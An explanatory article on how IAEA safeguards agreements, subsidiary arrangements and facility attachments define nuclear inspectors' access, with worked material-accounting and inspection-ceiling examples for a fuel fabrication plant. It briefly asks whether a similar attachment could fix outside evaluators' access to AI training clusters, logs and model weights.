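# Subsidiary arrangements and facility attachments: how nuclear inspection access is defined, and whether AI inspections could use the same device

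## What are subsidiary arrangements and facility attachments?

Subsidiary arrangements are technical documents in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a State set out how the procedures of a nuclear safeguards agreement apply in that State. Safeguards are the measures, mainly accounting, inspections, seals and cameras, that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material in peaceful use does not go into weapons. The arrangements consist of a General Part, which covers the whole State, and a facility attachment for each reactor, fuel plant or store. Each attachment specifies where inspectors may go on routine inspections, what they may measure and which records the operator must keep for them.

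### The layers of documents

Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

That obligation alone does not give inspectors access. According to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), the IAEA cannot apply safeguards within a State's jurisdiction until the State consents in a specific agreement, and joining the IAEA does not count as consent. For NPT parties without nuclear weapons, this is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the State accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful activities. The State negotiates the agreement with the IAEA, and the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body of member States, approves it. The IAEA publishes each agreement as a numbered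 information circular, or INFCIRC. Egypt's is INFCIRC/302 and Iran's is INFCIRC/214. Both parties must consent to any amendment, and the Director General must then inform all member States.

Negotiators have little room to vary the wording of a safeguards agreement. In 1971 the IAEA's Board approved a model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, and asked the Director General to negotiate from it. In its 1989 study the IAEA listed six Middle Eastern States with NPT agreements in force, and their texts differed only in the clauses on privileges and immunities, finance, earlier agreements and entry into force. Apart from those clauses, Egypt and Iran had the same agreement, although Egypt then had one 2-megawatt research reactor and Iran was building two 1,300-megawatt power units at Bushehr. Anything specific to a country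 or a plant has to go into another document.

The first part of the subsidiary arrangements is the General Part, which the government and the IAEA agree between them. The IAEA publishes a blank model, *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017), but does not usually publish the completed version for a given State. The model has ten codes, which run from channels of communication (Code 1) to report forms (Code 10). It was built up over time, with some pages dating from 1974 and others from 1992 and 1995. Codes 11 to 18 apply where a State also has an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more locations.

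The same two parties agree on the facility attachments, which also normally stay unpublished. A State needs one for every facility and one for each accounting area outside facilities, which may cover a hospital or a university that uses small amounts of material. The government and the IAEA amend or supplement the General Part or an attachment by exchanging notes, and the change takes effect on the date given in the notes.

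The rule for reporting lost nuclear material is spread across the layers. INFCIRC/153 requires a State to send the IAEA a special report "without delay" if it believes it may have lost more nuclear material than a certain limit. The General Part defines "without delay" as within 72 hours and requires the report to be made by cable, telex or telephone, followed by a letter. The facility attachment sets the limit, which makes sense because a loss that is ordinary in a plant handling loose powder would be alarming in a store of sealed fuel rods.

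The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says that subsidiary arrangements do not need the Board's approval. It still counts them as part of the legal basis of safeguards, along with the IAEA's Statute, the safeguards agreements and the protocols. The Board also keeps control of some matters that a State and the IAEA might otherwise settle between themselves. For example, INFCIRC/153 sets ceilings on routine inspection effort, which the two may change only if the Board finds the change reasonable.

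### Paragraphs 39 and 40 of INFCIRC/153

Two paragraphs of the model agreement provide the authority for subsidiary arrangements and facility attachments. Under paragraph 39, the IAEA and the State "shall make" subsidiary arrangements that specify in detail how the agreement's procedures apply, "to the extent necessary" for the IAEA to do its job effectively and efficiently. A State therefore cannot offer too little detail for inspectors to work from, and the IAEA cannot claim more than its task requires. Because the arrangements cover how to apply procedures already in the agreement, they are poorly suited to creating new ones.

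Paragraph 39 does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the parties have to agree. If they cannot, the general clauses on disputes apply. The parties first consult each other, then the Board considers the question if the State asks it to, and most disputes can go to a three-member arbitral tribunal as a last resort.

The second half of paragraph 39 allows the two sides to extend or change the subsidiary arrangements by agreement "without amendment of the Agreement". This matters because about ten other paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 leave details to the arrangements. Paragraph 42, for example, requires a State to describe a new facility to the IAEA as early as possible before nuclear material enters it, but leaves the time limit to the arrangements. The limit used to be 180 days before the material arrived. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the Board approved a modified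 Code 3.1 in 1992, under which the State must give early design information as soon as it decides to build the facility or to authorize building, whichever comes first. The IAEA then brought the new rule into effect through exchanges of letters with the States, so notice of a new plant was due earlier, often by years, without a change to any safeguards agreement. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it would stop applying it.

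The Board endorsed the new wording as policy for all States, but its approval did not bind any of them. Each government still had to agree to the change in its own subsidiary arrangements.

Under paragraph 40, the arrangements should enter into force together with the agreement or as soon as possible afterwards. The State and the IAEA must make "every effort" to achieve this within 90 days, and a later date needs the consent of both. The State must promptly give the IAEA the information it needs to complete the documents. In the model General Part, the IAEA gives a State 60 days from the agreement's entry into force to return completed questionnaires on its existing facilities. If the State takes all 60 days, the IAEA has only 30 of the 90 left to study the plants and settle an attachment for each, which is very little if the State has a large nuclear industry. The drafters seem to have expected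 delays, because paragraph 40 also entitles the IAEA to apply the agreement's procedures to the material in the State's inventory as soon as the agreement enters into force, even if no attachments are in place.

For States with very little nuclear material, a small quantities protocol suspends most of the detailed procedures. According to IAEA guidance, these States must still conclude subsidiary arrangements, but the protocol suspends the 90-day deadline. Under an Additional Protocol, the parties need subsidiary arrangements only if one side indicates that they are necessary, and another 90-day period then begins.

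### The basic terms, in one plant

A factory that makes fuel for power reactors helps explain the terms used in an attachment. Trucks bring drums of uranium oxide powder to a store at one end. The uranium is enriched to 4 percent, meaning that 4 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 percent in natural uranium. Workers press the powder into pellets, bake them in a furnace, load them into metal rods and bundle the rods into assemblies. The assemblies leave from a second store at the far end, and scrap and waste leave through a side door.

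Before the first drum arrives, the State sends the IAEA the plant's *design information* on a standard questionnaire. The questionnaire covers the plant's layout, the features that contain the nuclear material and the operator's accounting procedures, as well as the material's form, quantity, location and flow. The IAEA examines this information and uses it to work out the rest of the safeguards scheme. If the operator later plans a modification that matters for safeguards, the State submits an updated questionnaire.

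The IAEA uses the design information first to draw boundaries. A *material balance area* is an area for which the operator can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and can also take stock of everything inside when necessary. In the simplest case the whole factory is one such area. Suppose it starts the year with 10,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 4,000 and ships 3,900. The books then show 10,100 kilograms. If the workers stop the line, count and weigh everything, and find 10,092, the difference of 8 kilograms is "material unaccounted for":

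(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock = (10,000 + 4,000 − 3,900) − 10,092 = 8 kg

In a plant that handles loose material, some gap is normal and need not mean theft, since scales are imperfect and powder sticks to pipes. The IAEA glossary gives 0.3 percent as the expected relative measurement uncertainty for closing a balance at a uranium fabrication plant, and 8 kilograms is well within that. In a store of whole fuel assemblies, which an inspector can count, the gap should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation.

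A *key measurement point* is a place where the material is in a form that someone can measure to determine a flow or a stock. The factory's key measurement points for flows are the shipping dock, the waste exit and the scale at the receiving bay, and those for stocks are the powder store and the store of finished assemblies. The middle of the baking furnace would be a bad choice because nobody can weigh pellets there.

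A *strategic point* is a location, chosen during the examination of the design information, to which routine inspectors have access. Together, a plant's strategic points must yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. They include key measurement points, but also places where the IAEA only watches or applies seals. For example, the emergency exit of the finished-fuel store could be a strategic point. No uranium should ever pass through it, and an IAEA seal on the door would show if someone had opened it.

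Paragraph 76 of INFCIRC/153 gives inspectors on routine visits access only to the records and to the strategic points named in the subsidiary arrangements. If the facility attachment names no strategic point in the hall with the pellet presses, an inspector on a routine visit has no right to walk through that hall.

The ceilings on inspection depend on a unit called the *effective kilogram*, which weights material by its type and enrichment. Plutonium counts at its full weight, while uranium of 1 percent enrichment or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The factory's opening stock of 10,000 kilograms therefore comes to 10,000 × 0.04², or 16 effective kilograms. Reactors and plants for processing nuclear material are facilities by definition, whatever their size. Any other site is a facility if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram.

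### Why the negotiators wanted access confined to agreed points

States and the IAEA were agreeing on safeguards arrangements for individual plants before the NPT. The IAEA's system of the 1960s, INFCIRC/66, applied to particular facilities and shipments, usually ones that another country had supplied. Its text, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), obliged the State and the IAEA to agree on a system of records and a system of reports for each facility, but it set no limit on where inspectors could go inside a plant. David Fischer, a former Assistant Director General of the IAEA, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that the leading industrial States without nuclear weapons thought these rules left too much to the discretion of the IAEA's staff when they realized that the NPT would bring their whole nuclear industry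 under inspection.

Their worry was partly commercial. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, by von Baeckmann, recounts that several of these States feared safeguards would add to their industries' costs and raise the risk of industrial espionage, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon States would carry no such burden. They also had leverage, because a number of States with significant nuclear activities had signed the NPT but made ratification depend on a satisfactory safeguards agreement. The committee that the Board set up in April 1970 to draft the model had to meet their objections, or the treaty would have lacked the countries it most needed to cover.

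The committee needed 82 sessions to reach this outcome. Soon afterwards, Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* (1971) that the provisions of "primary significance" to States like his were the guarantees against undue interference. The first he listed was the rule that inspectors would normally check installations only at strategic points, which the State and the IAEA would define jointly.

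Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same set of articles, made an engineering argument. Imai wanted to divide the fuel cycle into building blocks and leave ordinary industrial work and proprietary information undisturbed inside each one. Safeguards would rest on a statistical evaluation of the material flowing between the blocks, with human inspectors as only one of several sources of evidence. This approach has a technical justification beyond protecting secrets. If the fuel factory's receipts, shipments and stocks balance within the expected error, an inspector learns little more about diversion by watching the pellet presses.

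The argument holds only for material that enters the accounting system. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, Fischer thought that INFCIRC/153 had focused attention on small discrepancies in declared plants and away from the likelier danger, a clandestine plant outside the system. The IAEA's staff had speculated about such plants in the 1960s, he wrote, but people regarded finding them as a job for intelligence services. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the remedy. Fischer and Ungerer disagree about how well the restriction served, but they agree on where it came from. Their agreement carries some weight because Ungerer had negotiated for an industrial State that wanted tighter limits, while Fischer had worked for the inspectorate that had to operate within them.

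Imai also observed that the delegates had not always shared the same understanding of what they were writing into the model, partly because time ran short, and so "a great deal has been left to the level of subsidiary arrangements". He thought that how the IAEA and the States handled those arrangements could easily change what the principles meant in practice.

### The question for AI

Applying the device to artificial intelligence requires a few more terms. *Model weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model; copying them is, for most purposes, copying the model. A *training cluster* is a set of linked AI chips used to train a model. A *training log* is the software's record of a training run, such as the settings, the data used at each step, the measured error, the interruptions and the saved copies of the weights. An *evaluator* is a person or organisation outside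 the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Like an inspector at the fuel factory, an evaluator needs enough access to reach a sound conclusion, while the developer has secrets to protect. Could an *AI attachment*, a document for each developer or each data centre, fix evaluators' access to clusters, logs and weights as a facility attachment fixes inspectors' access to a nuclear plant, and what would it have to contain?

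## What does a facility attachment specify?

A facility attachment specifies the details for one plant that the General Part of the subsidiary arrangements leaves open. It lists the plant's key measurement points, describes the typical batches of material, and sets how large a loss the State must report urgently and how often the operator must take a physical inventory. Completed attachments are normally unpublished, so the easiest way to see what one contains is to check which details the IAEA's model General Part leaves to the attachments.

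### The ten codes of the model General Part

In Code 1, the State names the authority that will deal with the IAEA, chooses whether letters go to that authority directly or through the State's mission in Vienna, and identifies the people inspectors should contact at each plant.

Under Code 2, the State describes its national system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, which every comprehensive safeguards agreement requires it to run. It explains how its plants measure what they receive, produce, ship and lose, how they estimate the errors in those measurements, and how they handle differences between a shipper's figures and a receiver's. For each of these tasks, it lists the relevant laws and the organisations responsible, and says whether each organisation has regulatory power, carries out audits or makes independent measurements. The IAEA can tell from these answers whether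 anyone in the country checks the operators' figures before they are sent to the agency.

Code 3 contains most of the deadlines. Apart from those for design information (Code 3.1), the main ones in the IAEA model are these:

| What the State sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Inventory change report, covering receipts, shipments and other changes in stock | Within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred |
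| Material balance report, with a list of everything in stock | Within 30 days after the operator completes a stocktaking |
| Clarification of an accounting report | Within 30 days of the IAEA's request |
| Special report on a loss above the attachment's limit, or on a change in containment | Within 72 hours |
| Special report on a possible loss or a significant delay during an international transfer | Immediately |
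| Notice of an export of more than one effective kilogram | Two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipment |
| Notice of an import of more than one effective kilogram | Seven days before anyone unpacks the material |

A "change in containment" here means an unexpected change, such as a breach in a wall, that would allow someone to remove material without authorization. Export and import notices give the IAEA time to measure or seal the material while it is still accessible. A State cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a large consignment, because smaller shipments to or from the same country also count if they would together exceed one effective kilogram within three months.

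The IAEA also has deadlines under Code 4. Twice a year, it must send the State a statement of the nuclear material that should be in the country according to the books. This statement is based entirely on the State's own reports, so it can reveal bookkeeping errors but not a theft that the reports conceal. On the model form in Code 8, the IAEA separately notes any calculated stock below zero, lists shipments for which it has found no matching receipt at home or abroad, and shows how late the State's reports arrived.

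The IAEA has 60 days after each inspection to send a summary of the results. Its conclusions are due within 60 days after the end of the month in which it verified a stocktaking. A State that disagrees with any of these statements should notify the IAEA within 30 days.

Code 5 lists the information the IAEA may publish: approximate totals of nuclear material in four classes, and a list of plants with a few basic facts about each. For a reactor, these facts include its nominal power. For a fuel fabrication plant, the IAEA may give only its name, its location, and whether it is of pilot or industrial size.

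Codes 6 and 7 are mostly forms. For example, a State that wants to end safeguards on uranium going into a non-nuclear product must explain on the form why nobody could practicably recover the uranium afterwards. Other forms cover exemptions, the return of exempted material to safeguards, and notices of exports and imports.

Code 9 covers inspection visits. An inspector carries a written assignment giving the type of inspection, the dates and the plants. If inspectors need visas, the State must grant them free, for multiple entries and for at least a year. The IAEA also sends the State a periodic inspection programme. For announced inspections, the programme form has a column for the number of visits to each plant, which depends on ceilings in the safeguards agreement. For unannounced inspections, it gives only the plants and the periods in which inspectors may come. The State may post someone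 at the plant to accompany the inspectors, but they need not wait if that person is absent.

Code 10 covers the report forms. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), it has two versions with different formats, and the State and the IAEA agree on which to use. Both supply standard codes for the type of inventory change and for the material's chemical form, physical form, irradiation status and container. These common codes let the IAEA match a shipment that one country reports with the receipt that another reports.

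### What the model leaves to the attachment

At several points the model General Part refers to the attachment instead of giving a rule. The attachment sets the loss limits and describes the changes in containment that require a special report. It specifies how often the operator must take a physical inventory, in which workers count or measure all the nuclear material in an area. It also determines whether the State reports inventory changes one by one or in a consolidated list, and which modifications to the plant require advance information. The attachment can also change the 60-day periods for the IAEA's statements on inspections.

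The attachment also specifies how long the operator must keep records, though INFCIRC/153 sets a minimum of five years. Under the IAEA model, inspectors may ask for clarification of a report only as long as the operator has to keep the relevant records, so the retention period also limits how far back the IAEA can reopen a question about the accounts.

A single rule for every plant would work badly for most of these items. Stocktaking, for example, may take little more than counting in a store of fuel assemblies, but a fuel factory has to stop production for several days and clean out its equipment.

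### Piecing together an attachment

Searches for the released text of a completed attachment have found none. The most explicit public list of what one covers comes from the United States, which as a nuclear-weapon State accepts safeguards voluntarily and lets the IAEA select plants from a list. An attachment there is an agreement between the government and the IAEA, so it does not by itself bind the company that runs the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with this by amending the plant's licence. Under the NRC's *Facility attachments*, a regulation usually cited as 10 CFR 75.15, the amendments specify the following, by referring to the attachment or otherwise:

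- the IAEA's material balance areas
- the types of modification that the operator must report in advance
- the procedures for material accounting and control
- the extent to which batch data and advance notices must include isotopic composition
- the items that the operator must explain in short notes attached to inventory change reports
- loss limits and changes in containment
- actions that the operator must take at an inspector's request
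- the procedure for documenting requests about expenses
- "other appropriate matters"

This list covers what goes into a licence, but it is also good evidence of what an attachment contains, because the NRC can meet the requirement by citing the attachment, which would not work if the attachment lacked these items. The regulation also provides for a "Transitional Facility Attachment", which the NRC puts into effect in the same way under a protocol to the US agreement. Places that report to the IAEA only under the Additional Protocol have neither kind of attachment, unless they are inside a plant that the IAEA has selected for safeguards.

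According to the IAEA handbook, an attachment also describes the plant and how safeguards apply there, and specifies the key measurement points for flows and stocks. It defines the typical batches, the procedures for stocktaking and the reporting codes to use in particular circumstances. It also records whether the plant may keep one account for all its uranium or needs a separate account for each category. The IAEA has drawn up model attachments for various types of plant as a basis for negotiation. At enrichment plants, the operator usually proposes areas and measurement points modelled on those at similar plants, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009).

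The subjects an attachment covers are thus fairly well documented, but neither the US regulation nor the handbook gives an actual loss limit or retention period for any plant. An attachment presumably also lists the positions of seals and cameras, since these count as strategic points. It is less clear whether attachments state the planned amount of inspection, because the model General Part puts the maximum for each category of plant in an annex and the American list does not mention the amount of inspection.

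### A fuel plant with three material balance areas

The fuel factory described earlier had a single material balance area. In a booklet on safeguards at different types of plant, the IAEA (1985) noted that such factories had no standard pattern and that some large ones were a single area. Its example, a medium-sized plant, had three areas: one for storing incoming material, one for processing, and one for assembling and storing the finished fuel.

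The division makes the accounts more informative. In the earlier example, the factory started the year with 10,000 kilograms of uranium, received 4,000 and ended up with 8 kilograms unaccounted for. Suppose that 3 of those 8 kilograms arose because the suppliers' scales read slightly higher than the factory's. With a separate account for the incoming store, that difference appears before the powder enters the process. Suppose also that only 1,000 kilograms of the opening stock were in the process area, with the rest in drums and finished assemblies. The remaining 5 kilograms can then be compared with the roughly 5,000 that were in the process area or passed through it during the year, instead of the 14,000 for the whole factory, so a real loss in the process would be easier to notice. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) points out that a single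 area can also keep the two kinds of difference apart if it has enough key measurement points.

The table below adapts the 1985 layout to the factory, which receives uranium oxide powder and so does not need the chemical conversion stage in the IAEA's example.

| Area | Key measurement points for flows | Key measurement points for stocks | Other strategic points, for seals or cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
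| Feed store | Receipt of drums; return of drums to a supplier; transfer to the process area | Drum store | Store for newly received drums |
| Process area | Arrival from the feed store; loading of pellets into rods; return of rejected rods; removal of scrap and waste | Powder and pellet stores; production line and testing station; scrap store; laboratory | Powder and pellet stores |
| Product area | Arrival of loaded rods; rod scanner; shipment of assemblies; return of assemblies for reworking | Rod inspection station and store; assembly area; final store | Stores for finished rods and assemblies |

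The most important boundary is where pellets are loaded into rods. Loading puts the uranium into numbered objects that an inspector can count. Until then, it is loose material that the operator has to weigh and analyse, with some error each time.

The production line itself is one of the points for measuring stock, so an attachment on this pattern would let inspectors reach the pellet presses, especially at the yearly stocktaking, when workers have stopped and cleaned the line. This is more access than Imai's idea of leaving the inside of each building block undisturbed would suggest.

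The IAEA chooses the points by considering how someone might remove uranium and hide the loss. A thief could replace enriched powder with natural uranium, so inspectors measure the enrichment as well as the weight. An operator could borrow assemblies from another factory to fill gaps on the day of an inspection, so inspectors may visit both factories at the same time. The 2017 guide adds that an operator could fail to record a delivery, so the IAEA compares the records of the shipper and the receiver. The guide also covers an operator that exaggerates its measurement errors to make a large gap look normal, so the IAEA checks the operator's claims about those errors.

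Seals and cameras have a smaller role in this kind of factory than in a reactor, because the material is accessible at every stage and moves along many routes. In the 1985 scheme, inspectors seal finished assemblies before shipment and material that will stay in store between stocktakings. They also seal batches they have already measured, so that nobody can present the same batch twice. They use cameras temporarily, to watch the material when they interrupt a verification. The newer IAEA guide suggests that automated monitoring could do more, with some of the operator's process data going directly to the inspectorate.

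### The records behind the reports

For each material balance area, the operator keeps accounting records and operating records. The accounting records show how much nuclear material should be present. They begin with supporting documents, such as the record of a weighing or a laboratory analysis, which workers fill in where the material changes hands or form. In a factory with many transactions, accountants may copy these into a chronological journal and then into a ledger, though a computerised system may not need the journal. The ledger starts with the result of the last stocktaking and adds or subtracts every later change, so it always shows the current book inventory. The IAEA handbook calls for a separate ledger for each category of material, with low-enriched and highly enriched uranium kept apart for inspections.

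Operating records show whether the figures in the ledgers are reliable. Under INFCIRC/153, they include instrument calibration data, sampling and analysis results, the steps taken to prepare for a stocktaking, and any investigation of an accidental loss. If a scale reads half a percent too high, the ledger may balance and still be wrong, but an inspector would find the error in the calibration data.

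The handbook compares the system to a bank, in which the national authority resembles the internal auditors and the IAEA the external ones. It adds that the comparison is limited because a banknote has its exact value printed on it, while nobody can know exactly how much uranium a drum contains.

### One batch from receipt to inspection

In this hypothetical example, a truck delivers 20 drums of powder containing 400 kilograms of uranium at 4 percent enrichment on 10 March. A single set of specifications covers all 20 drums, so the factory can treat them as one batch, the basic unit in reports to the IAEA. If one drum had a different enrichment, it would have to be a separate batch.

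The delivery comes to 400 × 0.04², or 0.64 effective kilograms. If it came from abroad, it would not require advance notice on its own. If the factory expected a second delivery of the same size from the same country within three months, the total would be 1.28, and the State would have to notify the IAEA of both.

At the receiving bay, workers check the drum numbers and fill in a document with the date, the type of change and an identity code. The accountants then enter 400,000 grams of uranium and 16,000 grams of uranium-235 in the ledger for the feed store. These are the supplier's figures, which Code 10 requires a receiver to use at first. On 14 March, the factory completes its own measurements and finds 399,600 grams of uranium. It records a shipper/receiver difference of 400 grams, dated 14 March, and keeps the first entry so that anyone reading the accounts can see both the original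 figure and the correction.

The factory sends its data to the national authority, which submits an inventory change report to the IAEA. Since the delivery was in March, the report is due by 30 April, 51 days after the truck arrived. The IAEA compares this report with the supplier's report of the shipment. If it cannot match the two, it will list the delivery as an unmatched transfer in its next half-yearly statement.

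By 30 April, workers may already have pressed the powder into pellets, leaving an inspector no drums to check. The IAEA guide describes a newer practice that avoids this problem. The operator declares each receipt to the safeguards authorities, normally on the same day, and keeps the drums in the store for an agreed minimum time before using them. Inspectors make random visits at short notice and tell the operator only on arrival which drums they have selected. Any delivery can be inspected, although the IAEA checks only some of them.

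If inspectors choose this batch, they count the drums, read the numbers and weigh a random selection. They can check the enrichment with a gamma-ray detector, without opening a drum. They may also take small samples for a laboratory, and the inspector and an official of the State or the factory then sign a transfer form. In the office, they trace the ledger entry back to the supporting documents and the original weighing. The IAEA says that discrepancies usually come from mistakes in recording or measurement, but it follows up each one.

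When the drums go to the process area, they cross a boundary between two material balance areas, so the factory reports a shipment from the feed store and a receipt in the process area. Workers then blend the powder with powder from other deliveries, after which nobody can follow the original 20 drums as a unit. Within the area, the factory has to report changes in how it divides the material into batches, but not movements. The uranium becomes countable again when workers load the pellets into rods. Inspectors can check finished assemblies against the records by serial number, and they can measure the uranium-235 inside with a neutron detector that fits around the assembly like a collar.

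The main check on the loose material comes at the stocktaking, which takes place once or twice a year in the 1985 scheme. The operator stops production for a few days, cleans out the process lines, measures the scrap, and tags and lists everything. Inspectors then test a random sample from each type of material. The State has 30 days to submit the list and the material balance report, and the IAEA compares the operator's figure for material unaccounted for with its own. In the IAEA's example yearly plan, this inspection takes 30 inspector-days, and 11 smaller visits during the rest of the year take 40 in total.

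The State has less time to report a sudden loss. If workers count the drums on 12 March and find only 19, about 20 kilograms of uranium are missing. If that amount exceeds the loss limit in the attachment, the State must submit a special report by 15 March.

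## How often may inspectors come, and where may they go?

INFCIRC/153 sets a ceiling on routine inspection for each type of plant, and the facility attachment lists the places inspectors may enter on those visits. The IAEA now sets the actual frequency of visits largely in an internal plan for each country. On other kinds of visit, inspectors can go to places that no attachment lists.

### The ceilings on routine inspection

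INFCIRC/153 measures inspection in "man-days", or inspector-days. An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours in total, so two inspectors who spend three days at a reactor use six. An inspector-year is 300 inspector-days. Under these definitions, time that IAEA staff spend in Vienna reviewing camera footage does not count towards a ceiling.

For most plants, the ceiling also depends on the number of effective kilograms, which weight material by type and enrichment. The multipliers vary widely:

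| Material | Multiplier | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 percent | 0.9² = 0.81 | About 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4 percent | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 625 kg |
| Uranium between 0.5 and 1 percent, including natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Uranium at 0.5 percent or less, and thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

Paragraphs 79 and 80 use the plant's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is greater. Throughput here means the amount that would leave the plant in a year if it worked at its nominal capacity. If E is the resulting number of effective kilograms, the yearly ceilings are:

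| Type of plant | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with E of 5 or less | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | One-sixth of an inspector-year |
| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched to more than 5 percent | 30 × √E inspector-days, but never less than 1.5 inspector-years |
| All other plants | One-third of an inspector-year, plus 0.4 × E inspector-days |

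A power reactor therefore has a limit of 300 ÷ 6, or 50 inspector-days. The reactor's size does not change this limit once it holds more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material.

For a fuel plant that handles 400 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 percent enrichment, the calculation is:

E = 400,000 × 0.04² = 640 effective kilograms

Ceiling = 100 + (0.4 × 640) = 356 inspector-days

The smaller factory in the earlier example had a stock of 10 tonnes, or 16 effective kilograms, so its ceiling would be about 106 inspector-days. The larger plant has 40 times as many effective kilograms but only a little over three times the ceiling, because every plant in this category starts with 100 days.

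A plant with 4,000 kilograms of plutonium has 4,000 effective kilograms, and its ceiling is much higher:

Ceiling = 30 × √4,000 ≈ 1,897 inspector-days

This is enough to keep five inspectors at the plant every day of the year. Because the formula uses a square root, doubling the amount of plutonium would raise the ceiling by only about 41 percent. The minimum of 1.5 inspector-years, or 450 inspector-days, applies when a plant has fewer than 225 effective kilograms, because the formula alone would then give a lower figure.

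A small increase in enrichment can also raise the ceiling sharply if it crosses the 5 percent line. If the 400-tonne plant switched to uranium enriched to exactly 5 percent, its ceiling would be 500 inspector-days. Slightly above 5 percent, the square-root formula would apply and the ceiling would be about 949.

The ceiling on reactor inspections seems to be a total for the whole State. INFCIRC/153 calculates this total by allowing 50 inspector-days for each reactor, so a State with six reactors has 300. On this reading, the IAEA could spend 80 of those days at one reactor if it spent fewer at the others. Paragraph 82 supports this reading because it provides for consultation if a State thinks the IAEA is concentrating too much effort on particular plants. That clause would be less useful if each plant had its own fixed limit.

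### Planned effort is usually a different number

Other parts of INFCIRC/153 reduce the actual inspection effort below these maximums. Under paragraph 78, the IAEA must keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Paragraph 81 lists criteria for setting the actual effort at a plant, including whether the material is loose or in countable items, how promptly the State reports, how independent the plant's operators are of the national accounting system, how much material the State trades with other countries, and new inspection techniques.

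The 1985 plan for a medium-sized fuel factory, described earlier, came to 70 inspector-days a year. The legal maximum for a fuel factory with more than five effective kilograms is at least 100, so the plan was well below it whatever the factory's exact size.

Technical goals often affect how often inspectors visit more than the ceiling does. In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect a diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. To meet this goal, the IAEA has to check the uranium about once a month, whether the ceiling allows 12 visits a year or 100.

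### Where each kind of visit may go

It would be easy to conclude that the facility attachment is where access is actually defined. This is true of routine inspections, but the IAEA has several other ways into a plant:

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection, early stage | Check the State's initial report on its nuclear material, and changes since then | Anywhere that the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material, until the arrangements specify strategic points | One week |
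| Ad hoc inspection of a transfer | Identify material before export or after import | The location in the State's notice of the transfer | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection | Compare reports with records, verify stocks, look into unexplained differences | Strategic points and records only | 24 hours or one week, depending on the plant; none if unannounced |
| Special inspection | Check a special report, or obtain information that other inspections have not supplied | Additional locations, in agreement with the State | As soon as possible after consultation |
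| Design information verification | Compare the plant with the State's description of it | Parts of the plant relevant to safeguards, including rooms without nuclear material | One week |
| Complementary access under an Additional Protocol | Look for signs of undeclared material or activities, resolve questions, confirm that a closed plant remains closed | Any place on a nuclear site, and various other locations | 24 hours, or two hours in some cases |

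For routine inspections, the 24-hour notice period applies to plants, other than reactors, that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, and to sealed stores of such material. Everywhere else, including at power reactors, the State gets a week's notice. The notice must include the inspectors' names, the plants they will visit and the period of the visit.

Once inside, inspectors may examine records, make their own measurements and check that the operator's instruments work. They may also watch workers take samples and obtain duplicates of those samples. They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. An inspector who wants a drum moved onto a scale has to ask the operator to do it.

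According to IAEA guidance, design information verification requires access beyond the locations inspectors typically visit, to places such as control rooms, storage rooms and multi-purpose rooms. Inspectors may need to see places that are too radioactive to enter while the plant is running, so they often combine this work with the yearly stocktaking, when operations have stopped. The visits continue from construction to decommissioning. At the fuel factory, an inspector with no right to enter a particular hall on a routine visit could therefore enter it on another day to check that it still matched the questionnaire.

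The visit might also show that the attachment is out of date, for example because the operator has added a second powder store. The old attachment does not name the store as a strategic point, so routine inspectors cannot simply include it in their round. The IAEA can inspect the new layout as part of design verification and then negotiate a change to the attachment. The State must report such modifications in advance, and if it does, this gap should not arise.

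A special inspection either adds to the routine inspection effort or covers information or locations that ad hoc and routine inspectors cannot access. The IAEA and the State must consult immediately when the need arises. If they disagree about access, they follow the agreement's dispute procedures. If the Board decides that an action by the State is essential and urgent, it can call on the State to act even while arbitration is under way. The IAEA says it has not often carried out special inspections, so they are a poor substitute for including a strategic point in the facility attachment.

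The IAEA has complementary access only in States with an Additional Protocol in force. On a nuclear site, it can selectively ask to visit any place to check for undeclared material or activity. It generally needs a more specific reason, such as an inconsistency in the State's declaration, to ask to visit a workshop elsewhere in the country that makes centrifuge parts. The Protocol prohibits the IAEA from seeking to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so these visits cannot become another round of routine inspections. The State can also ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see of sensitive equipment or information.

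If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or a design visit, the notice for complementary access can be as short as two hours, or even less in exceptional circumstances, so an operator would have little time to empty a building. The Protocol prevails where it conflicts with the safeguards agreement, so an attachment that lists only a few strategic points cannot exclude the rest of the site from complementary access.

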